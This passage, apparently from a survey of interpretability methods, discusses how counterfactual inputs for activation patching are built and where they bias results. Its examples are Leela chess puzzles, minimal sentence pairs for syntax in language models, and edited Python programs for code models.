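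Patching the third move's landing square had the largest effect in 112 puzzles, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. Patching the fifth move's landing square followed the same pattern, with a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 and hardly any in 11233. Cruz infers that Leela handles later moves with some of the same components as the third. Patching the seventh move's landing square had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filters to get about 2,200 of them. The weak network could assign the first move a probability of up to 20%, and Cruz dropped the condition on the reply.

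L12H12 is also more specialised than the averages suggest. Patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 in three-move 112 puzzles, but patching any single head had no strong effect in 122 and 123 puzzles. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while the head L12H17 mattered more in the rest.

Cruz also studied positions where Leela divides its probability between two first moves, A and B. Each move had to have a probability of at least 30% and lead to a predictable line. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. The edit had to pass the filters for both lines so that it would not favour one of them. About 600 of Lichess's 4,062,423 puzzles met all the conditions, and the four groups with results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

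Patching the landing square of move B consistently raised the odds of move A. This is weak evidence that Leela compares the two moves, because the probabilities of all moves sum to one, so anything that lowers B will tend to raise A. Patching the landing square of the third move in line B also often raised the odds of A. This is more informative because it suggests that the probability Leela gives B depends on how line B continues, and that the network represents both lines at once.

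None of the 4 million puzzles had both the 112 pattern and two different first moves that each led to mate on the third move, so Cruz composed positions that did. Leela did not always choose a move that led to mate, even in simple composed positions. L12H12 connected squares across the two lines in these positions, whereas in the real two-line puzzles it had connected squares only within each line. Cruz suggests that such positions may be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training, so the cross-connections could come from either the double mate or the strangeness of the position.

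### Puzzles that Leela solves and then loses

The results so far concern puzzles where Leela's final answer is right or nearly right. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They fed the activations after each layer directly into the final step that scores moves, which shows what Leela would play if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. They call these puzzles "forgotten".

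They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using nearly the same selection as Jenner and colleagues. Leela's final probability for the correct move is already low in a forgotten puzzle, so they had to change the first edit filter. They required the log odds to fall by at least 1.0, instead of requiring a probability below 10%.

Published descriptions of the method also differ. Cruz and Sandmann et al., who both built on the released code, give the weak network's puzzle thresholds as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply, not 10% and 50%. They also describe the third edit filter as requiring the position to get worse, while the original paper only rules out edits that make it clearly better.

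Patching gave the same pattern on forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and zeroing the one weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, zeroing that weight reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

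The look-ahead components were therefore active in puzzles that Leela got wrong. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela finally chose a quiet move, although most correct moves were checks or captures. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias Leela towards safe play. When they shifted the hidden state in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A large patching effect can thus identify a real computation whose result the network does not end up using.

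### A position without a past

Leela's input normally includes the current position and the seven before it. An edited position has no earlier positions because it did not come from a game.

Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history empty, repeating the current board, and making up a valid but meaningless sequence. Usually the output hardly changed, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they trained Leela further until it behaved the same with and without a history, and ran all their experiments on this version without any history. It plays and solves puzzles as well as the original. Some attention heads they had interpreted beforehand seemed to keep their functions, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

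Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original network. They downloaded the game behind each puzzle to get the real earlier boards, and gave the edited position the same history as the clean one, so the two inputs differ only in the current board. However, no legal move leads from the previous board to the edited one, so the full input is unreachable even if the edited board could arise in some other game. In principle, Leela could contain a component that responds only to this illegal transition and stays inactive in every real game. To check, they regenerated the edits and reran the patching in two other ways.

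| Setting | History in the clean run | History in the edited run | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, real history | the game's earlier boards | the same earlier boards | no legal move connects the history to the edited board |
| Original network, repeated board | the clean board in every slot | the edited board in every slot | no real game stands still for eight boards |
| Retrained network | none | none | its weights differ from those of the network in use |

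All three settings gave the same qualitative results. The retrained network ignores history, so none of its components can respond to a mismatch between history and board. Such a component is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of the third move's landing square. The sizes of the effects may still depend on the setting.

A fourth option would be to find a real game that leads to each edited board. Jenner and colleagues judged that generating histories for edited boards would be much harder than editing the board alone. A different game would also change the earlier boards, so the original and edited inputs would differ in more than the edit.

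### How the filters tilt the result

The weak network affects the results through the choice of both puzzles and edits. In 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Filtering raised that share to 83%. Jenner and colleagues found generally much stronger effects in these puzzles than in the rest, so averages such as 1.88 mainly describe sacrifices. In puzzles where the two squares differ, zeroing the special weight in L12H12 had *less* effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in those positions.

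The edit filters don't include any condition on the third move, so they don't guarantee that its landing square will matter. But an edit that ruins the first move while barely changing the weak network's output will often do so by spoiling the follow-up. The two boards then differ mainly in whether the follow-up succeeds, and only components that respond to this difference can show a patching effect. A component that favours checks in general could show no effect, even if it contributed heavily to the choice of a checking move.

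The method is therefore well suited to finding look-ahead, but the 1.88 figure does not measure how much of Leela's decision comes from look-ahead rather than simpler patterns. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. Repeating the patching with edits chosen without the weak network would directly test whether using that network biases the result.

The filters may also explain why patching the landing square of the opponent's reply has little effect when that square differs from the first move's landing square. Cruz found the same for the second and fourth moves in every group of puzzles, even though probes decoded both squares from the activations with high accuracy. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in their puzzles. If so, their selection made it obvious, because they kept only puzzles in which the weak network found the reply.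 And if the reply is the same on the clean and edited boards, the activations that represent it will be similar in both runs, so patching them will change little. Their other explanation is that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse.

An edited board also has its own best move, which can produce a misleading effect. Cruz noticed that squares outside the main line often became more important in the last layer. These were usually the landing squares of the move Leela would play on the *edited* board. Patching such a square adds support for that move, which takes probability away from the correct one. The effect therefore reflects the edited position more than how Leela processes the clean one.

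Some puzzles drop out because no edit passes the filters. Sandmann and colleagues report how many.

| Stage | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| At least one acceptable edit | 7,460 (86.3%) | 20,670 (87.6%) |
| Used for patching | 5,597 (64.7%) | 12,080 (51.2%) |

The first step discards a puzzle if every edit either leaves the right move good, makes the problem obvious to the weak network, or changes the position's value in the wrong way. The discarded puzzles are a modest share of the total, but they are unlikely to be a random sample.

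The second step removes more of the solved puzzles than the first step does. It excludes cases where the edited square is also a landing square in the main line, or where a later move returns to the first move's landing square, because patching could not separate the square's two roles. This is a sensible precaution, but the averages therefore leave out edits made directly on the squares of interest, such as a pawn placed on h4. The step also removes 42% of the solved puzzles that had an acceptable edit and 25% of the forgotten ones, which makes effect sizes in the two sets harder to compare.

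### Evidence that needs no edited board

Two of the three lines of evidence in the original paper do not rely on comparing boards. In the first, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations on the clean board. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. Sandmann and colleagues got 90% on their solved puzzles and up to 79% on the forgotten ones. Probe accuracy cannot show that Leela uses the information.

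The second line of evidence comes from setting attention weights to zero. Besides the weight in L12H12, Jenner and colleagues tested heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece. Of the 360 heads, they had identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook landed on, except to the square it came from. Leela could then still represent the move but would have more trouble working out its consequences, such as a mate along the h-file.

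This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same with the heads for other pieces or a random square had little effect. These controls matter because zeroing weights can put the network into a state that no real board produces, and damage from that should not depend so closely on the piece and the square.

Leela may still have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves, rather than working through the moves one by one. A stored pattern for "knight sacrifice, then rook mates on the open file" could also place information on h4 and pass it to g6. Cruz lists the inability to separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching as a limitation, and it also applies to the evidence from edited boards.

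The evidence from probes and zeroed weights is not entirely separate from the edits. L12H12 first stood out in patching with edited boards, and Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on that head. They also used the same filtered puzzles throughout, so the puzzles' bias toward sacrifices affects all three lines of evidence.

Sandmann and colleagues later measured how often Leela depends on the connection. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing all the head's other weights. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%, so the second head partly compensates for the first. Without the requirement that patching had detected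 look-ahead, zeroing both weights displaced the correct move in 32.2% of 3,781 puzzles, compared with 8.4% for zeroing the largest other weight in each head.

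## Minimal pairs of sentences

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words so far, so an experimenter can stop a sentence at any point. "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets" are both grammatical beginnings, but they need different verbs, "is" and "are". If the input stops before the verb, changing "key" to "keys" cannot break agreement, because the only word that must agree with the subject is the one the model is about to predict. The pair passes the tests for well-formed, reachable and typical inputs with hardly any work.

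Matching takes a little more care. Tests of grammatical ability usually compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which is no use for patching between two valid inputs. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted one such collection, SyntaxGym, whose agreement items come in four versions:

- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
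- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

The two grammatical versions differ in both nouns. Arora and colleagues therefore held the second noun fixed and cut the sentence before the verb, which leaves "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". This edit also changes whether the nouns match in number, since they differ in the first prompt and match in the second. No edit can change the subject's number without changing either the other noun or whether the two match. Averaging over prompts with singular and plural second nouns would balance the matching and mismatching cases.

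### One new gender, three new words

Changing one word in a sentence often requires changing others. For example, a study might vary the programmer's gender in the Spanish sentence "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code"). Changing only the noun gives "El programadora talentoso escribió el código", which is ungrammatical because the article and the adjective are still masculine. The correct version, "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", changes three words. The second "el" stays because it agrees with "código".

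Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, wrote a program that makes such edits in ordinary Spanish text. They justify the repairs with a causal graph in which the writer's intended meaning determines each word's dictionary form and each noun's grammatical features. These together determine the written words, from which the network computes its hidden state. In the graph, the article and adjective take their gender from the noun.

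When an intervention changes the noun's gender, the article and adjective change as a result, so these changes do not count as further interventions. By this standard the pair is matched, even though three words differ.

The program uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. For each suitable noun, it copies the sentence, changes the noun, and then changes the articles, adjectives and verbs that must agree with it. When changing gender, it edits only nouns for people and animals, because a noun like "puente" (bridge) is always masculine and has no feminine version.

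The program does not check whether the result makes sense. It changes "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") to "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"), which is grammatical but far from typical. Amini and colleagues want such sentences because gender and context are correlated in ordinary text, and these sentences break that correlation.

Amini and colleagues want their counterfactuals to be grammatical, but a native speaker who checked 100 edited sentences found 73% correct (76% for gender and 70% for number). They consider this acceptable and leave improvements to later work, so roughly a quarter of the counterfactuals in their results are presumably faulty.

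### What changing the gender does

To measure the effect of gender, Amini and colleagues ran both versions of each sentence through a network and averaged the difference:

effect = average of (hidden state for the masculine version − hidden state for the feminine version)

An easier estimate needs no counterfactuals. It subtracts the average hidden state for originally feminine sentences from the average for originally masculine ones. However, the result reflects both gender and anything else that differs between the two sets, such as how often they mention childbirth.

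Each estimate is a direction in the hidden state. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. At the noun in BERT, the two estimates had a similarity of 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for number. Building counterfactuals therefore changed the estimate noticeably for gender and very little for number.

The average effect also partly predicts what happens in individual sentences. Amini and colleagues hid a word from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and added the average effect to the hidden state at that word. This moved the predictions towards those for the edited sentence. For gender, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of predictions fell by 59% to 86%, depending on whether the hidden word was a noun, an adjective or an article. For number, it fell by 56% to 70%. The estimate that needs less computation did somewhat worse for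 gender and slightly better for number.

The odd sentences were most clearly useful in a test of probes. Probes trained on ordinary text predicted the noun's gender from a summary of the whole sentence with over 90% accuracy. When the test set also contained the edited sentences, accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above guessing. The probes had evidently relied on context that usually goes with one gender.

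None of this shows which of the three changed words the network uses. BERT reads in both directions, so its hidden state at "programadora" can also reflect "la" and "talentosa". Reverting only one of the three words would make the sentence ungrammatical, much as flipping one disc makes an early Othello board unreachable. Researchers can avoid this problem by using Spanish words that have the same form in both genders, such as "artista" (artist), "inteligente" (intelligent) and "mi" (my).

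| Pair | Only word that changes |
|---|---|
| El artista inteligente / La artista inteligente | article |
| Mi programador inteligente / Mi programadora inteligente | noun |
| Mi artista talentoso / Mi artista talentosa | adjective |

Pairs like these would show whether a network can detect gender from each word alone, but not how much it relies on each word when all three agree. Redundant cues can mask one another, as in the OR gate. Methods such as AlterRep avoid repairs by changing a grammatical property in the hidden state and leaving the sentence unchanged.

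### Filling slots in a template

Most researchers avoid repairs by writing templates in which no other word has to agree with the one they change. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) uses six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. In some, the subject comes right before the verb ("The athlete confuses"). In others, adverbs or a phrase with its own noun separate them ("The mother behind the cars approves"). The counterfactual prompt changes only the subject's grammatical number.

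Let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one. Their measure of the total effect of changing the subject then comes to

total effect = 1 / (y for the singular prompt × y for the plural prompt) − 1

If the network gives the right form 50 times the probability of the wrong one on both prompts, the total effect is 1/(0.02 × 0.02) − 1 = 2,499. The formula also cancels any general bias towards one verb form. If such a bias triples the odds of "are" whatever the subject, perhaps because the word is common, y triples for the singular prompt and falls to a third for the plural one, so their product stays the same.

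With the subject next to the verb, the total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the network. Putting a noun between them lowered the effect, while adverbs raised it. When Finlayson and colleagues then patched individual neurons, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers if the subject was next to the verb. If even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero.

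Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, but part of the contrast may arise simply because GPT-2 predicts the verb from its hidden state at the last word. If that word is the subject, the edited information is already there. Otherwise attention has to move it there, and a patch can only have an effect before or while that happens.

*CausalGym* extends the approach to 29 tasks. For each task, it uses 400 pairs to find a direction in the hidden state and 100 to test it. The intervention replaces an activation's component along this direction with the value from the counterfactual run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *CausalGym* measures the effect with a log odds-ratio. If "is" and "are" have probabilities of 90% and 5% before the intervention, and 30% and 40% after it, the score is ln(90/5 × 40/30), or about 3.2.

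Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding the direction in Pythia, a family of open language models. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction so that the patched network gives the counterfactual answer. In the one-billion-parameter model, DAS scored 10.74, while a linear probe's direction scored 3.66 and a random one scored 0.03.

They then replaced the right answers with arbitrary words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The network should have no mechanism for this, but DAS could still find directions that produced the arbitrary words. With performance on this control subtracted, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24. Even with well-matched pairs, then, a flexible enough method can create an effect instead of finding one.

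### Does a mechanism carry over to other constructions?

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes several words earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The sentence can end at "liked", but replacing "who" with "that" removes the gap, so "liked" then needs an object after it, such as "him".

English has many constructions with fillers and gaps, and linguists generally think they share some structure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests this in Pythia, using templates for seven of them, including the cleft ("It was the boy that the man liked"). All the templates put the filler, article, noun and verb in the same order, so that positions correspond across constructions. Boguraev and colleagues trained a DAS direction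 on all but one construction and tested it on the one left out.

The directions transferred to the new construction much better than to two controls: subject-verb agreement and a task with the same answers but no filler. The directions also depended on animacy, which is whether the object was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Animacy has no structural role in standard accounts of these constructions. The table shows the average log odds-ratios implied by the regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to their results.

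| Position patched | Same construction, same animacy | Same construction, other animacy | New construction, same animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 7.09 | 10.83 | 6.77 |

At the filler, a direction worked better on a new construction with the same animacy than on a familiar construction with the other animacy. So some of what DAS found there is about "who" and "what", or people and things, rather than gaps. At "the", which is the same word in every sentence, construction and animacy mattered about equally. The effect there was still 1.83 when both changed, which is better evidence of something shared. Directions transferred weakly from one-clause to two-clause sentences once the first verb had appeared.

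### Tokens, frequency and plausibility

A grammatical pair can still be awkward to patch because language models split many words into several tokens. If "programadora" takes one token more than "programador", every later word shifts by one position, and a patch from position 6 to position 6 copies the activation of the wrong word. CausalGym handles this by matching the last token of each slot in the template.

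Some edits unavoidably change a sentence's length. For example, removing the filler "the boy" from "Actually, the boy the man liked" gives the shorter counterfactual "Actually, the man liked". Length also matters when researchers compare the probabilities of whole sentences, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore kept only pairs of equal length when they used BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

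Frequency is harder to match. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 favoured the right verb more strongly for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, so a patch from singular to plural may not mirror one from plural to singular. CausalGym includes every pair in both directions. Constructions also differ in frequency. In a sample of 16,622 web sentences, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses and only 6 pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was ..."). Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, which may mean that the network handles them with mechanisms it learned from common ones.

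Plausibility can change along with the variable under study. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how language models choose between "her" and "them" in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. Their clean prompts resemble "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a natural next word. The counterfactual prompts replace "sister" with a word like "bike", which makes "her" more natural. They generated 300 prompts of each kind, all the same length, and used a single token for each person or object.

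Both prompts are grammatical, but besides breaking up a group of two, the edit replaces a person with a thing that John would not wave at. In Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, patching identified two attention heads in layer 23. A head that only distinguished people from things might also show an effect in this comparison.

Dang and colleagues' second counterfactual changes "and" to "with", so that the prompt begins "When John saw Mary with her sister". The sister is still a person and John can still wave at her, but the models are much less likely to continue with "them". A head in layer 17 that feeds into the later heads attends to the sister when the word is "and", but hardly at all when it is "with". This fits grouping better than animacy, although an attention pattern does not by itself show what a head contributes.

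### Improbable is not ungrammatical

A sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, like the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsensical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) note in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* that earlier researchers had found that simple language models gave this sentence a much higher probability than ungrammatical shuffles of its words.

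Gulordava and colleagues turned the example into a general test. They took sentences from ordinary text and replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) explains why this replacement is needed. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", a network could find the subject without using grammar, because parks don't bark. In a nonsense version such as "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy", meaning doesn't help the network choose between "barks" and "bark" as the next word. The recurrent networks that Gulordava and colleagues tested did worse on nonsense sentences, but the drop was smaller than it would have been if they had relied only on meaning or familiar word sequences.

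The same replacement would be a good check on patching. A researcher could build each minimal pair twice, once with sensible words and once with random words of the same type, and see whether the same components have an effect. If they do, plausibility probably doesn't explain the effect. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because nonsense is off-distribution and the network might handle it differently for that reason alone. The Spanish sentence about a man giving birth is a milder case of this problem, since only one combination in it is strange.

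### When position or a single word stands in for syntax

Sentences built from templates are so regular that a model can seem to follow a grammatical rule when it is following a simpler one. In nearly all of the structures that Finlayson and colleagues used, the subject of the verb is the second word. In "The mother behind the cars", the competing noun, "cars", is the fifth. They found one attention head in GPT-2 Small that always focused on the second word and another that always focused on the fifth. Within these templates, a head that finds the second word is indistinguishable from one that finds the subject. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that attention in the lower layers may respond largely to the positions of important words.

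Patching attention heads between the singular and plural prompts of each minimal pair gave inconsistent effects that may be noise. The head that focuses on the second word stood out only when heads were set to zero. This would be expected if the head's attention depends on position. It attends to the second word in both prompts, so changing the subject's number cannot show why it attends there. Adding openings of different lengths, such as "Yesterday" or "As everyone knows", would separate position from grammatical role.

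A test that relies on one particular word can mislead in the same way. English allows "any" in "No consultant has shown any interest" but not in "The consultant has shown any interest". Linguists call "any" a negative polarity item and say that "No" licenses it. CausalGym tests this by replacing "No" with "The" at the start of the sentence. A network could pass by learning a general rule about negation or by learning only that "No" makes "any" more likely.

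The natural response is to use many templates and words, and check that the result holds across them. Kumon and Yanaka used seven filler-gap constructions, eight constructions that license negative polarity items, and a vocabulary of 4,275 words. They varied the fillers, and also the answers in the filler-gap sentences, so that the effect could not depend on any single word. For each construction, they also wrote a second template that shared no vocabulary with the first. They consider this a stricter test than that of Boguraev and colleagues, which used some of the same answers in training and testing.

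The DAS results did not hold when the template changed, which suggests that the directions DAS learned had fitted features of the training sentences. Ordinary activation patching, which involves no training, gave a similar pattern on both templates. In the billion-parameter Pythia, the same three attention heads carried information from the filler to the verb across the filler-gap constructions. These heads also stood out in 20 sentences from real web text, but all 20 contained embedded questions, so this checks only one type of construction.

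In a further test that did not depend on the original pairs, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and ran the network on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same, even when the gap was in a position that never occurred in the original pairs, such as after a preposition. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also rose, but only when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore track relations between distant words in general, which the filler-gap pairs alone would not have shown.

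The negative polarity constructions showed no shared mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka suggest this is because licensing combines grammar with meaning in ways that vary between constructions. But their counterfactual edits also vary: one pair replaces "if" with "while", another replaces "fastest" with "fast", and a third drops "Has" from the start of a question. Each edit changes whether "any" is allowed, but also changes something the others don't. Different components could therefore show up in each comparison even if the network had one common step for licensing "any".

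## Edited programs

A program can fail at several levels after an edit, and a separate check exists for most of them. Take a chain of assignments that prints 3:

```
a = 3
b = a
c = b
print(c)
```

| Edit | Parses | Passes a type checker | Runs to the end | Looks like ordinary code | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line becomes `a = 7` | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Second line becomes `b = = a` | no | no | no | no | nothing |
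| First line becomes `a: int = "3"` | yes | no | yes | no | 3 |
| Second line becomes `b = x` | yes | no | no | no | nothing |
| Third line becomes `c = b // 0` | yes | yes | no | no | nothing |
| Both uses of `a` become `__tmp0` | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

A type checker examines a program without running it and looks for mismatches, such as text where the code declares a whole number. Python ignores such declarations when it runs the program, so the third edit still prints 3. Renaming only one use of a variable leaves `x` undefined, so the program stops with an error, while renaming every use is harmless. Changing the first number is the only edit here that passes every check and changes the output, which explains why researchers favor it.

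### Running the program gives the answer

Code has a large advantage over chess and grammar because running the edited program gives the correct counterfactual answer. Jenner and colleagues had to rely on Leela's own probabilities to decide whether an edit had spoiled a move, and Amini and colleagues needed a native speaker to find out how many of their sentences were grammatical. A Python interpreter can run an edited program in milliseconds, so researchers can check thousands of pairs. They can also record the value of every variable after every line to check claims about intermediate steps.

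Running the program also reveals edits that are useless for patching. If the third line becomes `c = a`, the program computes its output differently but still prints 3, so there is no second answer for a patch to move the network towards.

*The Path Not Taken* (2026) defines the reverse task of finding a new input that makes a program take a chosen branch or produce a chosen output. The task generally gets harder as the branching gets more complex, but running the program once shows whether a proposed input works.

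### Following a number along a chain

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer from scratch on longer versions of the chain above. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line such as `#c:`, which queries the value of `c`. Variables are single letters and values are single digits. The answer is one to four assignments ("hops") away, and the other assignments form distractor chains, some of which branch off the relevant one. The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and its accuracy on unseen programs was over 99.9%.

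The counterfactual program differs from the original only in the number at the root of the queried chain. Any digit can replace any other, so the edited program always runs, keeps its length, and is as typical of the training data as the original. The edit also changes the value of every variable that depends on the root, including those on distractors that branch off the chain. These changes follow from the rules of the language, just as changing a Spanish noun can change its article.

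Wu and colleagues patched one token in one layer at a time and counted a patch as successful if it changed the network's top prediction to the new digit. Suppose the relevant lines are `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and the query is `#z:`. Patching worked first at the 8, then in later layers at the `b` on the right of the second line, the `q` on the right of the third, the `z` in the query and finally the colon, where the network gives its answer. One attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the network represents different hops similarly. In four-hop programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment, so patching did not trace the whole route.

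In programs with the number on line 1 and two or more hops, the model instead copied the digit to the colon at layer 1, skipping the chain. The training history explains this shortcut.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | answers with a digit, but not systematically the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | jumps to 56% | often gives the number on line 1 or line 2 |
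| 34,000 to 105,400 | climbs from 56% to over 99% | follows the chain |

The shortcut is useful because the program generator favours extending long chains, so their root numbers tend to come early. The network kept the line-1 shortcut even after it had learned to follow chains. For answers on line 1, patching the colon in an early layer succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. The network's accuracy on unfamiliar programs also suggests that it kept the shortcut. It handled chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was on a later line, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

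If an edit changes the root number in line 1 from `b = 8` to `b = 5`, a network that follows the chain answers 5, and so does one that copies line 1. The output alone can't distinguish these two mechanisms, and Wu and colleagues could tell them apart only because patching showed where the number travelled. Redirecting a link, for example by changing `q = b` to `q = d`, would distinguish them by the output, because a network that copies line 1 would not change its answer.

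Some of their other tests did involve names. They found a small part of the hidden state that encodes digits and another that encodes variable names, and swapped each between programs. The swaps succeeded 92% of the time for digits and 87% for names. But a linear probe for the complete program state did badly. At the best layer, it got 31% of assigned variables right and the whole state right only 9% of the time.

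Wu and colleagues infer that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. This can't be the full explanation, because the network processes tokens from left to right and the query comes last. When it processes `q = b`, nothing in the input so far shows whether the query will be about `q`. The network more likely stores each line's value at that line's own tokens, so a probe that looks for all 26 variables in one place finds few of them.

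A network trained only on such programs may also differ from one trained on ordinary text. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) used short arithmetic problems to look for components that copy a variable's value in LLaMA-13B, a general language model. Some of their prompt pairs change a variable's value, which should affect these components. Others change the arithmetic operation, which should not affect them, and this helps rule out components that respond to any change in the prompt. According to Wu and colleagues, the search found nine attention heads and one feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately).

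### When a name disagrees with the code

Unlike a single-letter name, a function name such as `is_even` hints at the function's output. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what happens when such hints are wrong. They wrote 45 triplets of short Python functions. In one triplet, the aligned version tests whether a number is even, and its hint matches the code. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the hint and leaves the code alone. The third keeps the original hint but changes a 0 in the code to a 1, so that the function tests for odd numbers.

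All the versions run, and all four models studied split the changed parts into the same number of tokens, so later positions line up. Changing the code reverses the correct output, but changing the hint does not affect it.

Abdelsalam and colleagues asked each model to predict the output. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Model | Hint and code agree | Hint changed | Code changed |
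|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average drop was 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading hint implied. These made up as much as 49% of a model's answers.

These figures do not estimate how often misleading names cause models to fail in general, because a pair entered the dataset only if at least one of the four models got the aligned version right and followed the hint on the conflicting one. With 45 pairs and four models, there are 180 combinations for each kind of edit, and this rule guarantees that at least 45 of them are failures of this sort. That alone would produce an average drop of 25 points, less any cases where a model got only the conflicting version right. The rule also affects the significance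 tests, which compare the observed drop with zero. The failures were spread across all four models, which the rule does not guarantee.

The rule makes more sense for patching, which needs two inputs that the model treats differently. For each pair, Abdelsalam and colleagues copied activations in both directions and measured recovery, where 1 means that the patch moved the model's preference between the two answers the full distance. The largest effects came at three kinds of place:

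- the changed tokens, around layer 2, with a median recovery of 1.01
- a few unchanged tokens in between, around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52
- the last token, around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00

High recovery at both ends is expected, as it was for the edited square and the first move's landing square in chess. The tokens in between are more informative. In one pair where the hint changed from "even" to "odd", patching the 0 in the code had a strong effect even though the 0 was identical in both versions, so the network had evidently moved information from the hint to the code. Such tokens were rare, with a median of one per run. Their median recovery of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3.

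The models also wrote unit tests, short checks that a function returns the expected value. The share of correct checks fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points when the hint and the code disagreed. These tests covered the same functions, but the selection rule used only output prediction, so it does not force this drop in the same way. Up to 15% of the checks used inputs for which the hint and the code imply the same result, so those checks pass without revealing the disagreement.

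### Edits that should change nothing

Functions written for an experiment may not resemble the code a model learned from. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, used real Python and TypeScript files from GitHub. They removed one type annotation and had StarCoderBase, a code model, fill it in. If the model was right, they kept editing the program, without changing its behavior, until the model got the type wrong. Each edit renamed a variable or a programmer-defined type, gave a built-in type a new name, or deleted another annotation.

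In one 70-line file, the model correctly predicted that a parameter called `config` was a `dict`, Python's lookup table. When the parameter was called `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up.

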